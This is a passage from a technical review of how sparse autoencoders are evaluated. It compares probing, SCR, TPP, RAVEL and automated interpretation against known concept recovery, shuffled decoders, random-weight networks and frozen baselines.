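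### Correlation with known recovery

A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five types at seven L0 values each, then rebuilt three of the proxies for this data and calculated their rank correlation with the direction form of the MCC. Chanin could not include automated interpretation, which needs text, or RAVEL, which needs a language model.

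These SAEs can represent only about the 4,096 most common concepts. Tasks about rarer concepts serve as a negative control, because scores on them should not depend on how well the SAE recovers the common ones. Some probing tasks combine two or three concepts, since a network may represent one human concept as several.

| Proxy and tasks | Smallest k or N | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common concepts (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
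| Sparse probing, combinations of common concepts | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single rare concepts (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common concepts (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare concepts (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common concepts (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery best, with correlations of up to 0.87 on common concepts but little correlation on rare ones. At N = 10, TPP has no correlation with the MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1, so SAEs whose features fire at the right times tend to score lower on TPP. TPP also tracks the MCC better on the control tasks than on the real ones.

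SCR's correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 looks acceptable, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than Chanin's oracle, an artificial SAE with the true directions of the 4,096 common concepts and their exact strengths. This is probably because the oracle has exactly one feature for the unwanted concept, so removing ten features also deletes nine that represent other things. An SAE that spreads the unwanted concept over several features loses less unrelated information. This would also explain why better SAEs score lower as N grows.

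Chanin adds that the correlation for SCR ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on other versions of the synthetic model. Three of these versions had only five trained SAEs each, so chance could explain much of the range. The oracle result is stronger evidence against SCR.

### Why high probing accuracy can hide poor recovery

Sparse probing accuracy with k = 16 was near its ceiling on single common concepts, exceeding 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the MCC of these SAEs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

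Logistic regression can undo mixing. If one feature responds to rain and, half as strongly, to umbrellas, and another responds only to umbrellas, the regression can subtract half of the second from the first to isolate rain. Logistic regression also chooses its own threshold. A feature with a value of 5 when its concept is present and 1 when it is absent is always active, which lowers its F1 if any nonzero value counts as firing, but a threshold of 3 separates the two cases perfectly.

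Most importantly, probing uses only the feature values, not the decoder, whose columns determine the MCC. Suppose that an SAE's feature values are exactly right, but each decoder column adds the directions of two other concepts, at full strength, to the correct one. If the three directions are perpendicular, the probing accuracy is still 1, but the column's cosine similarity to the correct direction is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

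Chanin confirmed this on Gemma-2-2B by shuffling the decoder columns of a trained SAE, so each feature was paired with another feature's direction. A second control had random weights and about the same L0 as the trained SAE. The scores come from a reduced version of the tests and can't be compared with the earlier scores.

| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
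| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric and advises against SCR and TPP. Yet shuffling the decoder leaves the sae-probes score unchanged and reduces SCR to zero. Sparse probing can track the MCC across ordinary SAEs because training usually improves the encoder and decoder together. Sparse probing alone is not enough to judge a change that affects only one of them. Chanin's encoder improvements on synthetic data were this kind of change, since they raised F1 much more than the MCC.

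The last column also shows that an SAE with random weights scores below a trained one on all six metrics, although the difference for TPP is only about one and a half standard deviations. The automated interpretation score of 0.694 is roughly what always answering "no" would get.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

The opposite control is to train the SAE as usual on a randomized network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that no information about the word could reach the SAE.

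In many settings, features from random networks were about as easy to describe as features from trained ones. Only the last control scored near chance. Reconstruction did not clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones either.

The features found in random networks explain much of this. One fired on the word "tasks", another on "small", and another on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". A random network scrambles the vector for each word but does not erase it, so an SAE can find the word again in later layers. These features are correct in the sense that the word did help generate the activation, but they don't correspond to anything the network learned.

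Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained networks this number tended to rise in later layers, and some features that responded to many tokens were still easy to describe. Features in random networks kept responding to only one or a few tokens. Automated interpretation does not score the more abstract features higher, so its average score does not show the difference.

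The result does not hold in every case. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference. The chess SAEs also did far better on the trained network than on the random one. Chess properties such as a fork depend on several moves together, so features for single tokens are not enough to detect them.

### SAEs with random parts

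Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE must be trained to get a good score. They began with synthetic data containing 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. The SAEs matched the data in number of features and L0.

When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Since TopK succeeded on the same data, the activations contained enough information to recover the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues think that a strict limit on every input leaves less room for wrong solutions.

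In a more realistic version, some concepts were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the concepts.

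It is unclear how far this ranking of SAE types generalizes. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered concepts best and Matryoshka worst, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among five types that did not include TopK. Korznikov and colleagues use a different score, which averages over all true concepts, including those that an SAE has no room for. BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which both studies tested, rank in opposite orders, so the training setup or the score must affect the ranking.

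For language models, they built three baselines, each with one part of the SAE fixed or restricted:

- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder columns keep their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- *Frozen encoder.* The directions that determine when features fire stay random. The SAE learns only thresholds and the decoder.

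The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing with RAVEL. The baseline scores are the best results from different baselines. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does poorly on RAVEL, and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, which falls well behind on probing with five features. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score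 above 0.7.

Their significance tests also show more of a difference than the word "match" suggests. Across two language models and several baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

Some of the ties on RAVEL between baselines and trained SAEs are uninformative for another reason, which is that hardly any edit succeeded with either. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52 and the trained SAEs 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5.

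### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but it is much less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a true direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 columns is below 10⁻³¹⁵. No column can therefore match an arbitrary concept exactly, but the columns may still learn about concepts.

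Requiring a column to keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still allows a great deal of learning. Such a column can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. If training makes that second direction a concept's direction, the column has a similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random columns would reach only about 0.1. For comparison, the fully trained SAEs in Chanin's synthetic test had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79.

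Tightening the restriction to 0.95 lowers the maximum possible similarity to about 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for probing with one feature fell from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are smaller than expected if the scores depended on accurate columns, which supports the criticism of the metrics. But 0.31 is still three times the best match expected by chance.

The frozen decoder's columns are fixed, but sparse probing does not use them, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed. The frozen-decoder baseline's probing score of 0.69 therefore reflects its encoder, which is still trained. The frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for probing. It scored 0.64 with one feature, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained from single coordinates of the activation at the same layer. Random features selected from a very large set were thus no better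 than the network's own coordinates, while the trained SAE reached 0.72.

### Whether the SAEs or the metrics are at fault

These results could mean that SAEs learn little beyond what random directions provide, or that they learn a lot that the metrics don't detect. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second reading and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation rather than a judgement on SAEs. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

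The evidence against the metrics is more direct, because it doesn't depend on how good SAEs are. Shuffling an SAE's decoder clearly breaks it, but neither probing nor automated interpretation detects the damage. SCR ranks an oracle, which is perfect by construction, below a third of the trained SAEs.

It is harder to show that SAEs learn little, because we can't base that claim on proxies we have already rejected. Korznikov and colleagues make this mistake when they infer from the competitive scores of partly frozen TopK SAEs on Gemma that TopK's success at recovering synthetic concepts does not carry over to language models. If a good score doesn't prove recovery, a frozen SAE could score about as well as a trained one that did recover the concepts.

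In tests where researchers know the concepts, SAEs learn more than random baselines, as they did with legal en passant captures in chess. But they also miss many concepts, particularly rare ones, so faulty metrics do not explain all of their poor results.

Running the frozen baselines on data with known concepts would better distinguish the two explanations. If a soft-frozen SAE matched a trained one on the proxies but had a much lower MCC, the proxies would be poor measures of concept recovery. If its MCC were also similar, the trained SAE would have gained little from being free to move its columns. For new SAEs on language models, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and reporting the gap for each metric over several runs. Clearly beating the baselines would be better evidence that a new type of SAE had learned something, although a large gap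 on probing would still not be evidence about its decoder.
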